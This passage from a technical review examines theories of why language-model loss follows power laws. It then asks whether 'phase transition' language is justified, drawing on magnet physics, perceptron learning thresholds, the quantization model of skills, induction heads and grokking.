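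No constant in the formula is fitted to the curve it predicts, which makes this the most demanding test of any of these theories. However, the inputs are not fully independent of model training, because there are too many possible contexts to measure H(n) by counting, so γ is estimated from the losses of trained models. Several architectures, including two that are not transformers, gave the same value of γ, which supports treating it as a property of the text. For WikiText, the links between tokens follow one power law at distances up to about 32 tokens and another beyond, and the prediction uses the first. If the theory holds, the exponent should change once there is enough text for the usable context to exceed that distance.

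The second step of the derivation is also an assumption. It held for contexts of up to 12 tokens, where the models' remaining errors shrank faster than the overall loss. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks. Their largest runs reached a usable context of a few tens of tokens. They leave open whether the theory holds at the scale of current models, which process more than 100,000 tokens at once.

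The two predicted exponents differ by only about 1.6 standard errors, so these results are weak evidence that different texts have different exponents. The exponents also can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's, which apply to the loss after subtracting a constant. Here, when the learning curves are stretched to coincide, the whole loss follows the power law, as though the irreducible loss were zero.

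### Features that share space

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) drop the idea that a small model ignores rare features. A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. Vocabularies have more than 50,000 tokens, but the models they consider have widths of at most a few thousand, so the tokens cannot all have non-overlapping directions. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap.

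Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. For ν directions in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

(ν − m) / (m × (ν − 1))

which is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. For 50,000 directions it is 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 at a width of 2,000. If the loss comes from features interfering with one another, doubling the width should therefore halve it.

Liu and colleagues studied this in a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and tries to reconstruct the list. They used a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights to control how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the network kept only the most frequent features, and the loss matched the sum over the missing features. The loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong overlap, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether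 the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. The exponent rose above 1 only when the frequencies were very unequal, and for that case they have a rule of thumb but no proof.

They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m. They fitted the loss against width, with a constant for each family and test text, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06.

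The overlaps are weak evidence on their own, since random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Token frequencies are stronger evidence. They fall roughly as 1/k, so a is close to zero. If tokens were the features and the model ignored the rare ones, extra width would barely reduce the loss, but in real models the loss falls much faster with width.

A cleaner test would change the width without changing the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues came close to this when they compared wide and deep networks. They varied the width by a factor of about 3.4, and the loss hardly changed. Liu and colleagues allow for a second source of loss that depends on depth and might offset the effect of width, but they don't know its formula. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mainly added layers.

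### Clusters at a threshold

The sum over missing features assumes a power law in the data. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to explain where that power law comes from using percolation theory, the study of how randomly connected points form clusters. Brill models all possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are connected if the same rule gives the right output for both, and a cluster of connected points is a subtask that a model can learn as a unit.

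The result depends on the fraction of neighbours that are connected. Above a critical value, one giant cluster dominates the data, and learning resembles the resolution-limited regime of Bahri and colleagues, with small exponents in high dimensions. At the critical value, clusters come in all sizes, and the number of clusters with s points falls as s^(−5/2) if the grid has at least six dimensions. Brill concludes that the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^(−2), so a is 1. The loss should then fall in inverse proportion to the number of parameters the model can use, and as D^(−1/2) with the amount of data D.

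The ranking step looks doubtful. Brill ranks clusters by the chance that a random point belongs to a cluster of at least size s, which falls as s^(−1/2). Counting the clusters of at least that size instead gives s^(−3/2), which makes the size of the k-th largest cluster proportional to k^(−2/3). Sizes that fall this slowly have no finite sum, so the derivation above no longer works.

Brill's simulations don't test this step, because they grow each cluster outwards from a starting point, which favours large clusters in the same way. The simulations used up to 316 clusters per dataset and predicted each point from its nearest known neighbour, without a neural network. Over 50 random datasets, the error followed the predicted curves well.

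Brill treats the predicted exponents as the best any model could achieve. Chinchilla's exponent for data is below 0.5 (0.28 or 0.37, depending on the fit), which Brill takes to mean more efficient learning may be possible. Under this interpretation, a measured exponent counts against the theory only if it is higher than predicted. Brill also argues that useful datasets are probably near the critical value, because data far below it would be close to random and data far above it would be very hard to learn. This is a plausible argument about which datasets people choose to work with, but nobody has measured the connected fraction for text.

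### Similar exponents from incompatible mechanisms

These accounts cannot all be the main reason why language models follow scaling laws. A model cannot both ignore rare features and represent all of them with overlaps. Yet the predictions are hard to tell apart:

| Account | Needs a power law in the data? | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maloney and colleagues | Yes, in variances | a | a |
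| Zou and colleagues | Yes, in frequencies | c × a | a/(1+a) |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Yes, in entropy and correlations | None given | γ/(2β) |
| Liu and colleagues | No, with strong overlap | 1 in width, or 0.40 in parameters | None given |
| Brill | Derived from random clusters | 1 in width, or 0.39 in parameters | 0.5 |

The conversion from width to parameters uses the shapes of the Chinchilla models. Brill offers 0.39 as one possibility, for the case where a model's usable capacity grows with its width. In that case, the last two rows both predict a loss proportional to one divided by width, but for unrelated reasons. Chinchilla's measured exponent of 0.34 or 0.35 is fairly close to both rows, and also to the 1/3 that *Neural Scaling Universality* derives in another way, so agreement with a single number near 0.35 is poor evidence for any of these mechanisms. Power-law losses also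 don't require a power law in the data, since the random walks in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* produced them without one.

Several mechanisms could operate together, each limiting the loss at a different scale or for a different resource. Liu and colleagues address width, and Cagnetta and colleagues address data, so their accounts don't conflict. But a combination with enough free constants could fit any curve, so it would predict little until someone measured those constants separately.

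Experiments that change the assumed cause would distinguish the accounts better than fitting more curves. Making rare features rarer should change the exponent for model size if small models ignore those features, but should barely change it if small models give them overlapping representations. Weakening the correlations between distant tokens should change the exponent for dataset size if Cagnetta and colleagues are right. Most such experiments have used artificial data.

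Like the theorems of classical statistics, these derivations concern limits, and they apply to a real system only as far as its data meet their assumptions. Unlike a fitted curve, they give a reason why the power law would end, but they differ on how it ends. In Maloney and colleagues' model, learning from noisy data speeds up to the classical 1/D rate once the features run out. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, progress from more data stalls when the usable context reaches the longest text the model can process at once, and a longer context window would restore it.

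## What a phase transition is, and what a power law does not show

Researchers derive scaling laws to explain a smooth decline in loss. But people often say that larger models have entered a new phase, and "phase" has a precise meaning in physics.

A phase transition is a singular change in the large-scale behaviour of a system, such as a jump, as some condition passes a particular value. The condition is called the control parameter, and the changing quantity is called the order parameter. The Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, is a grid of N spins, each of which points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. The order parameter is the magnetisation, the average of the spins when up counts as 1 and down as −1. The control parameter can be the temperature or the strength of an external magnetic field.

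At low temperatures, nearly all of a magnet's spins point the same way. If a weak external field changes direction from down to up, the magnetisation jumps from about −1 to about 1, which is a first-order transition. Heating the magnet without a field produces a second-order, or continuous, transition. The magnetisation shrinks to zero without a jump, but ever more steeply as the temperature approaches a critical value.

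### Sharp only at infinite size

A magnet with finitely many spins cannot jump. Its average magnetisation is a weighted average over a finite list of arrangements, and the weights change smoothly with the field. In a very cold magnet, only the all-up and all-down arrangements matter, and the average works out to tanh(N × h), where h is the strength of the field in suitable units:

| Field (h) | 100 spins | 10,000 spins | Infinitely many |
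|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The more spins a magnet has, the weaker the field needed to align them. A real magnet has around 10²³ constituents, so the rise is far too steep for any instrument to distinguish from a jump. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, therefore call it an unwarranted extrapolation to say that real transitions are singular. Confirming a true jump would take infinitely precise control of the field. Continuous transitions are also rounded in finite systems. For example, an infinite magnet's response to a small field would be infinite at the critical temperature, but a finite magnet's response has a finite peak slightly away from that temperature.

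Lavis and colleagues therefore argue that one finite system is not enough to be certain of a transition. One has to compare systems of different sizes and check that the change keeps getting sharper as they grow. They reject a looser definition by the philosopher Paul Mainwood, under which a finite system has a phase transition whenever its infinite counterpart has a singularity. By that definition, four spins in a square would have one. Mainwood also worried that whether a finite system counts as having a transition might depend on how people choose to take the limit. Lumley's question about which infinite sequence a dataset belongs to applies here too.

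### Why scaling laws invite the comparison

Near a continuous transition, many quantities follow power laws. Magnetisation, for instance, shrinks as a power of the distance from the critical temperature. Quite different materials can share the same exponents, which physicists call universality. A physicist who sees a power law in a neural network's loss will naturally think of critical points. Several scaling-law researchers, including Kaplan and Maloney, came from theoretical physics.

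"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) ends by comparing the scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. Kaplan and colleagues hope that somebody will find the "statistical mechanics" behind this "thermodynamics". But the ideal gas law is an odd model for sudden change, because it describes a gas whose molecules don't attract each other, and such a gas never condenses into a liquid.

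The same discussion contains the phrase "more is different", the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, summarise Anderson as arguing that each level of scale has its own properties and needs its own theories. They think this makes it reasonable to expect abrupt reorganisations in large neural networks. That goes further than Anderson's argument as they summarise it, because a new level of description may become useful gradually, and Anderson's thesis gives no size at which this should happen. Kaplan and colleagues used the phrase more cautiously, with the example of the economy, whose smooth growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

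### From a power law to a sudden change

The argument that a smooth scaling law is a sign of a coming capability jump is roughly as follows. Loss follows a power law, and power laws appear at critical points, so language models must be near a critical point. Critical points separate phases, so enough additional scale should carry a model into a new phase with new abilities.

One problem is that power laws have many other causes. The typical error in estimating a coin's bias falls as n^(−1/2), and no coin is near a critical point. The sum over features that a model has missed also gives a power law, although the features in that derivation don't interact at all. Sethna (2022), in *Power laws in physics*, mentions word frequencies and incomes as further examples, and warns that power laws are easy to fit but hard to measure and interpret well. (Brill's percolation model does involve a critical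 point, but it is a property of the data, and enlarging the network doesn't move the data away from it.)

Even in a system with a critical point, a good power-law fit can give the wrong exponent. Sethna's example is a simulated magnet that reverses in avalanches as the external field increases. Over a limited range, avalanche sizes followed a convincing power law with an incorrect exponent. Finding the right one took more than four powers of ten in avalanche size and simulations with a billion spins. Many systems also cross over smoothly from one power law to another as they get larger. Sethna recommends a scaling collapse, which means measuring the same curve at several system sizes and checking whether a single rescaling makes all the curves coincide. Cagnetta and colleagues ran this kind of test on learning curves for different context lengths, and its success supported their theory of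 how models use context. That theory involves no phase transition, so a collapse alone doesn't establish one either.

The inference also mixes up two kinds of transition. Power laws are typical of continuous transitions, where the order parameter does not jump. It does jump at a first-order transition, but usually no power law precedes the jump. For example, a cold magnet's magnetization jumps when the applied field changes direction, without a power law beforehand.

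A pure power law in model size has no special size, since a tenfold increase has the same proportional effect from any starting point. If there were a critical size, one would expect a power law in the distance from that size, which would not be a straight line when plotted against size on log-log axes. The straight line is therefore, if anything, weak evidence against a transition in the loss within the range measured, and it provides little evidence about other quantities.

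A better version of the argument uses finite-size scaling, the theory of how transitions look in finite systems. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, that language models follow its standard formula. With simplified symbols, this is

m ≈ N^(−b) × F((g − g₀) × N^c)

where m is the order parameter, N is the number of model parameters, g is a separate control parameter with critical value g₀, b and c are positive exponents, and F is a smooth function. If g equals g₀ exactly, the second factor is constant and m follows a power law in N at every size. Making the system larger then never takes it out of the critical state.

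If g differs slightly from g₀, the power law holds only until N is around |g − g₀|^(−1/c). With c at 0.5 and a difference of 0.001, that is about a million. Beyond that size, the system's behavior reveals which phase it is in. Growth could therefore reveal something new after a power law. But the change is a gradual bend, and its position depends on g, which nobody can determine from the power law. To support this account, researchers would need to identify g, vary it, and show that the bend moves as the formula predicts. The models in *Latent Object Permanence* would be difficult to use for this test because they come from several developers and differ in much more than size.

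### The proportional limit

Some learning systems have phase transitions that theorists can calculate. The calculation usually requires the proportional limit, in which the numbers of examples and parameters both go to infinity while their ratio stays fixed.

Linear regression shows how this differs from the classical limit. Suppose a statistician fits k parameters to n noisy examples with independent, normally distributed inputs. As a multiple of the noise variance, the extra squared error on new data is approximately k/n in the classical limit and exactly k/(n − k − 1). With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, both formulas give about 0.01. With 110 examples, the classical formula gives 0.91, while the exact value is 11.1.

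In the proportional limit, with k/n equal to a constant φ below 1, the extra error becomes

φ / (1 − φ)

which goes to infinity as φ approaches 1. This is the peak that Lavie, Levi and Kahn found in their polynomial fits, part of a pattern known as double descent. The classical limit cannot show the peak because it keeps k fixed, so that φ goes to zero.

The peak is a singularity, with φ as the control parameter, but whether it appears depends on how one trains the model. In Maloney and colleagues' model, a suitable penalty on large parameters removed it. Kaplan and colleagues did not observe such a transition in their language models.

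### A perceptron that learns all at once

The clearest case of a jump is the binary perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. In the binary version, every weight is either 1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random examples, and a "student" has to find weights that reproduce all the labels.

In 1990, Géza Györgyi used methods from statistical physics to predict a sudden transition to perfect generalisation at about 1.245 examples per weight. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many perceptrons fit all the examples below this value, but above it, in a typical problem, the only one that fits is the teacher, the perceptron that labelled the examples. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby developed a broader theory in *Statistical mechanics of learning from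 examples* (1992). They found that networks with continuous weights and smooth responses eventually improve according to an inverse power law, whereas networks without these properties can jump from poor to perfect generalisation if they can represent the rule exactly.

These calculations relied on the replica method, which had not been rigorously justified. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996) showed how to prove similar behaviour by counting. They sorted the possible students into shells according to their error, then asked how many in each shell would agree with all the training examples.

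Take the students that differ from the teacher in a fraction f of their weights. There are about e^(N × H(f)) of them, where

H(f) = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f)

For inputs spread evenly in all directions, each of these students has an error rate of

ε = arccos(1 − 2f) / π

The chance that one of them gets all m training examples right is (1 − ε)^m. Multiplying the number of students by this chance, and writing κ for the number of examples per weight, m/N, gives the expected number of survivors:

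e^(N × [H(f) + κ ln(1 − ε)])

Physicists describe this as a competition between entropy, the first term in the square brackets, and energy, the second. If entropy wins, the expected number of survivors grows exponentially with N. If energy wins, it shrinks towards zero. The balance tips at a different κ in each shell:

| Weights that differ from the teacher's | Error rate | Examples per weight to eliminate the shell |
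|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 14.4% | 1.28 |
| 15% | 25.3% | 1.45 |
| 30% | 36.9% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Students close to the teacher disappear early because there are few of them and they make surprisingly many mistakes. The last to disappear have about 15 per cent of their weights wrong. Once κ exceeds 1.448, no imperfect students remain, and the bound on the error drops straight from about 25 per cent to zero.

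The bound of 1.448 is higher than 1.245 because it uses the expected number of survivors. Students with similar weights tend to survive together, so a few unusual training sets with very many survivors can keep the average high even when a typical set has none. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, had found the same threshold for the expected number, improving on the 2.0821 examples per weight in an earlier proof. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that the replica predictions were correct and gave the critical value as about 1.249.

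### Why classical rates miss the jump

The standard bound for a finite class treats every student with an error above some level as though its error were exactly at that level, so it ignores how many students are in each shell. For the binary perceptron, it gives an error of roughly N/m, which falls smoothly as the number of examples m grows. The bound guarantees perfect generalisation only when it falls below the smallest possible error of an imperfect student, which is about 1/√N. Haussler and colleagues point out that this takes around N^1.5 examples. For 10,000 weights, that is about a million examples, whereas the transition comes at about 12,500.

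The bound is still true, and no bound that holds for every distribution of inputs could be much tighter. Haussler and colleagues get a sharper result by assuming the distribution is known, but their method covers only finite classes.

The other classical approach keeps the class fixed while the number of examples grows, and it does not show the jump for a different reason. With N fixed, there are finitely many students, and the expected error eventually falls exponentially, as in the first of Bousquet and colleagues' three cases. That exponential fall occurs far beyond the transition, and the jump becomes sharp only if N grows too.

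Whether there is a jump can also depend on the rule to be learned, even when the class of rules and the inputs stay the same. In another example from Haussler and colleagues, each rule accepts an example only if every input in some subset of N yes-or-no inputs is "yes". Suppose the true rule accepts everything. Each random example then rules out about half of the remaining inputs as possible requirements, so the learner needs about log₂ N examples. With 1,024 inputs, the expected error of the worst rule that still fits is 86 per cent after 8 examples, 39 per cent after 10 and 12 per cent after 12. With a million inputs, the same drop happens between 18 and 22 examples. The drop takes four examples in both cases, but four is a smaller share of the total when there are more inputs. Measured as a share of the total, the drop becomes a jump only in the limit as N goes to infinity. If the true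 rule rejects everything instead, the bound on the error declines slowly, roughly as (log κ)/κ, where κ is now the number of examples divided by log N.

A proved transition also need not appear in practice. Above 1.249 examples per weight, the data determine the answer, but finding it may be much harder. The efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues studied reaches perfect generalisation only above about 1.493 examples per weight, and they know of no efficient method that does better. They also tried a rule that depends on whether the size of the weighted sum exceeds a cut-off. In theory, the best learner goes from guessing to perfect generalisation at one example per weight, but an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers needed far more data and learned the rule only approximately.

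Language models have practically continuous weights, so the binary perceptron is a poor model of them. For one type of continuous weights, Barbier and colleagues found that a perceptron's error declines smoothly, with no transition. But continuous weights don't rule out jumps in more complicated networks. In the binary perceptron, performance can change suddenly as the amount of data grows gradually, and this doesn't require a power law.

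### What varies and what goes to infinity

In all these examples, as in the magnet, the size of the system and the control parameter are separate quantities. The transition becomes sharp as the size goes to infinity, and changing the control parameter moves the system across it. In discussions of emergent abilities, model size usually has to serve as both the system size and the control parameter.

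Increasing a model's size alone need not take it through a phase transition. Binary perceptrons trained with exactly one example per weight stay on the side of the transition where generalisation is imperfect, however large they get. Developers who follow the Chinchilla rule similarly keep the ratio near 20 tokens per parameter as models grow. If language models had a transition in that ratio, scaling by this rule would make it sharper without taking a model through it. Under the 2020 advice, a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the ratio by a factor of about 24, so a model could cross such a transition, but in the direction of less data per parameter.

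One can repair the analogy by separating the size of the model from the size of the task. A task may require a certain number of facts or steps, and the control parameter could be the amount of data or the number of model parameters relative to that requirement. Scaling up would then carry the model past a critical ratio. But a sharp transition would require the task's size to go to infinity, and a real task has a fixed size, so its transition would be rounded, perhaps heavily. To test this account, researchers would need to compare similar tasks of increasing size and check that performance rises more steeply with the ratio as the tasks get larger, which a single steep benchmark curve can't show.

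### When the word "phase" is justified

To use "phase transition" literally, a researcher should therefore name a control parameter distinct from system size and an order parameter that distinguishes the two phases. They should then show, by experiment or by calculating the infinite-size limit, that the change sharpens as the system grows. Otherwise the change could be a crossover, which may be fast but remains smooth even in an infinite system.

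Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) come close to meeting this standard in *Phase Transitions in Attention*. They study a network with one attention layer, the component that lets a transformer use information from other positions in a text. At each position, the network has to output the token just before it. The control parameter is the number of training examples. The two order parameters measure how much the network attends to all positions equally and how much it attends to the correct one. The theory takes the model's width to infinity, and then the sequence length.

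With softmax attention, the standard type, they find a first-order transition. At around 300 training examples, a copying pattern overtakes another attention pattern as the most probable one given the data. Linear attention, a simplified type, first goes through a continuous transition to attending to everything equally, then gradually crosses over to copying. Results from ordinary training and from random sampling of networks both agreed with the theory. The work shows that a network with continuous weights can have a first-order transition, and the calculation distinguishes that from a crossover. It covers only one small task and one layer, so it doesn't show that a whole language model has phases.

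The evidence from Hong and Hong is much weaker. They trained a language model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and found that several statistics of its vocabulary changed together early in training. The change may be real, but results from one model can't show whether it would be sharper in a larger one.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) claims that scaling laws "have phases." The study compares 63 models from 16 families on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. For each step up in model size within a family, Amin divides the change in the TruthfulQA score by the change in the HellaSwag score. In most families this ratio, called the coupling, is negative for small models and positive for large ones. As models in these families grow, better reasoning first comes with less truthfulness and later with more.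 The loss of the Pythia models falls smoothly throughout.

This is an interesting pattern, but it doesn't meet the standard for a phase transition. The control parameter is the number of model parameters, so no separate system size is left to vary. Amin's own formula for the coupling is

coupling = s × log₁₀(N / N₀)

where s is a constant for each training recipe and N₀ is the critical size. This is a straight line in log N that passes through zero at N₀, and nothing singular happens there. Any smooth curve that falls and then rises has a slope that changes sign in this way.

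The critical size is also hard to determine. It ranges from 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon, though this variation alone is no objection, since different magnets have different critical temperatures. But for Pythia, the family analyzed in most detail, the estimate is 3.5 billion with an interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends past the largest Pythia model, at 12 billion. Amin also reports a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores across all eight Pythia models, two of which are above the supposed critical size. A correlation that strong is hard to reconcile with a reversal within the family.

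When Amin divided both scores by the width of the model, the correlation became positive in all five families tested this way. Amin takes this as a sign that narrow models have a bottleneck at their output, but acknowledges that dividing two bounded scores by the same growing number can itself create a positive correlation. An order parameter should not depend so heavily on the choice of units. The data are better described as a trade-off between two test scores that weakens with scale and then reverses at a model size that depends on the training recipe.

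## Smooth totals made of abrupt parts

A smooth loss curve can hide sudden changes, because the loss is an average over many kinds of prediction. If a model abruptly learns to continue numbered lists, its loss on list numbers drops sharply, but the average hardly moves because list numbers make up a tiny share of all text.

In this context, people use the word "jump" for three different things:

- **A jump over training time.** One model goes from failing a task to succeeding at it within a short part of its training run.
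- **A jump over model size.** Among fully trained models, those below some size fail and those above it succeed.
- **A jump in the chance of success.** Some training runs succeed and others fail, although they differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The share of runs that succeed rises steeply with size.

One kind of jump can occur without the others. If models of every size learned a task suddenly, halfway through training, performance would jump over training time but not over model size.

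### Skills that a network has or lacks

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the best-known account of how abrupt parts can add up to a smooth total. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, after Max Planck's quanta of energy. (This is unrelated to the engineering sense of "quantization", which means rounding a network's parameters.) They assume that a network has either learned a skill or has not, that networks learn skills in order of usefulness, and that the share of predictions that need the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−(1+α)).

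The loss then follows a power law with exponent α, as in the simplest of the earlier derivations. The idea that networks learn each skill completely or not at all was only a simplification in that derivation, but here it is a conjecture about real networks.

A small example shows why nobody would notice. Let α be 0.5, and let every prediction need exactly one skill, with a loss of 1 nat if the network lacks the skill and zero if it has it. Each skill takes up 1,000 parameters:

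| Parameters | Skills learned | Average loss | Loss where skill 500 is needed | Cut in average loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.617 | 1 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.236 | 1 | 4.4% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.076 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.05% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.0077 | 0 | 0.005% |

From 10,000 parameters upwards, each tenfold increase in size divides the average loss by between 3.1 and 3.2, close to the 3.16 of an exact power law. The curve falls in steps, but after the first few dozen skills they are too small to see. When the network reaches 500,000 parameters, the loss on predictions that need skill 500 falls from 1 to 0, but the average loss falls by only 0.1 per cent.

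As with Zou and colleagues' gradual frontier, the line would have the same slope if every skill improved gradually over, say, a tenfold range of sizes. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with skills that improve abruptly, but is not evidence for them.

The exponents offer an indirect test. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, or if its learning time is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, the exponent for data should be α/(1+α), where α is the exponent for model size. Zou and colleagues derived the same relation. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this argument to training on limited text, where repeated passes add no new rare skills and the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of unique text. But the relation doesn't fit Chinchilla well. The exponent for model size in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit implies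 0.26 for data, not the fitted 0.37.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes a similar problem with the quantization model, which usually predicts too small an exponent for training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which each skill starts to improve when the previous one is complete. This makes the exponents for model size and steps equal, which is closer to published results. However, both models predict no improvement with size if skill frequencies fall as 1/k, roughly as word frequencies do.

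### Parity tasks with an exact solution

Michaud and colleagues tested their model on an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input contains 100 random bits and a label identifying which of 500 subtasks applies. Every subtask has its own three positions among the 100 bits, and the network must predict whether those three bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. Some subtasks appear much more often than others, with frequencies that follow a power law with an α of 0.4.

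Small networks trained on this problem behaved largely as predicted. Their average loss followed approximate power laws in model size, data and training steps. On each subtask, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped during training. Each subtask also had a rough threshold in model size, below which networks failed it and above which they solved it, so performance on individual subtasks jumped with both training time and model size.

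Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out when each skill should appear. Their simplified learner has the right answer function for every skill built in, and only has to learn how strongly to use it. That strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, like weights in successive layers of a network. Each number grows in proportion to the other, so progress is very slow at first, then speeds up, and levels off once the skill is complete. As a share of its final value, the strength of skill k after training time t is

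1 / (1 + (1/r − 1) × e^(−c × p × t))

where r is the starting strength, p is the skill's frequency and c depends on the learning rate. The formula has no discontinuity. But if r is one millionth, the strength stays below 10 per cent for nearly three quarters of the time it takes to reach 90 per cent, and on a chart the rest looks like a jump.

The time needed is proportional to 1/p. The main experiment uses an α of 0.6, so the second skill takes 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth 13 times as long.

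A real network also has to discover the answer functions. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single skill and fitted one constant for each resource. The network learned 22 times more slowly than the idealised learner, and needed about 800 examples and four hidden units per skill. With these constants fixed, the theory predicted fairly well when each of five skills would appear in a two-layer network as training time, data or size increased. In a transformer, the time at which each skill appeared followed the predicted power law in the skill's rank.

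Once the network had begun to learn a skill, it took longer to perfect it than the theory predicted. With only a few examples of a skill, it also learned less than predicted, so the skill improved more abruptly as data increased. The results for network size varied a lot between runs because some networks used their few hidden units for a rare skill and did not learn a more common one.

These tasks are discrete by design. Someone who knows only two of the three positions in a parity task can do no better than guess. Each input also involves a single subtask and carries a label that identifies it, so a network could hardly learn the data except one subtask at a time. The experiments show that skills learned abruptly can add up to a power law, and that theorists can sometimes predict when each skill will appear, but they don't show whether ordinary text is made up of skills like these.

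### Looking for discrete skills in text

Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped at one particular model size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. The researchers call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or on many, and suggest that polygenic tokens draw on several skills.

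This explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They had only one run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

They then tried to find the skills directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters of the smallest Pythia model most affected the prediction of each. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numerical sequence. When ranked, the group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24 on log-log axes, compared with a predicted −1.08. But the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with any α from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes most measured exponents for model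 size.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after the fact, and that the quanta they find often don't correspond to recognisable skills. It also criticises the usual assumption that quanta are independent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites some evidence against this assumption from language-model checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The models learned component tasks before the composite tasks that use them.

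The evidence for jumps over training time is better. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits changes in the loss between groups of similar examples. In models trained on arithmetic and on English, it reports groups whose loss fell abruptly while the overall curve stayed smooth.

### Induction heads and grokking

The two classic examples of sudden learning date from 2022, and both are jumps over training time.

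An attention head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and an induction head is one that continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how well models use earlier text by comparing their predictions of the 500th token with their predictions of the 50th. The 500th was better predicted by less than 0.15 nats until training had covered about 2.5 billion tokens, and by about 0.4 nats after 5 billion. Induction heads formed in the same period. However, the loss rose on the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, because the models now gave "Dursley" a higher probability.

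After the change, the difference stayed at about 0.4 nats in models of many different sizes. So the ability jumped during training but not with model size, except that one-layer models never formed induction heads. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models improved too. In small models, removing the heads weakened the ability. For the largest models, they had only correlations from about 15 checkpoints. The ability is so widely useful that learning it left a visible bump in the average loss. Most abilities would be used too rarely to have that effect.

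Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has memorised its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who named it in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only remainders. The transformer got nearly all of those equations right within 1,000 training steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half.

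Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed that a similar jump had a gradual build-up. They took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, and found that it turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotation. They could then track how well the network would perform if it used only the rotation method:

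| Passes over the data | What happens inside the network | Performance on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training examples | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method develops gradually | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | A penalty on large weights removes the memorised answers | Improves suddenly |

The network had mostly learned to add before its test score improved. But this measure of progress depends on knowing how the finished network works, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Grokking also occurs only when training data is limited. With enough examples, training and test loss fell together, though still sharply.

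### The same size with different outcomes

Most charts of ability against model size show one training run per size, which can mislead if luck plays a large part. Suppose the chance that a run learns a task is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five increasing sizes, and a run scores 90 if it learns the task and 5 if it doesn't. Averaged over many runs, the score rises evenly from 13.5 to 81.5. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5 to 90, at a size that depends on luck. In nearly all other cases, the score goes up and down.

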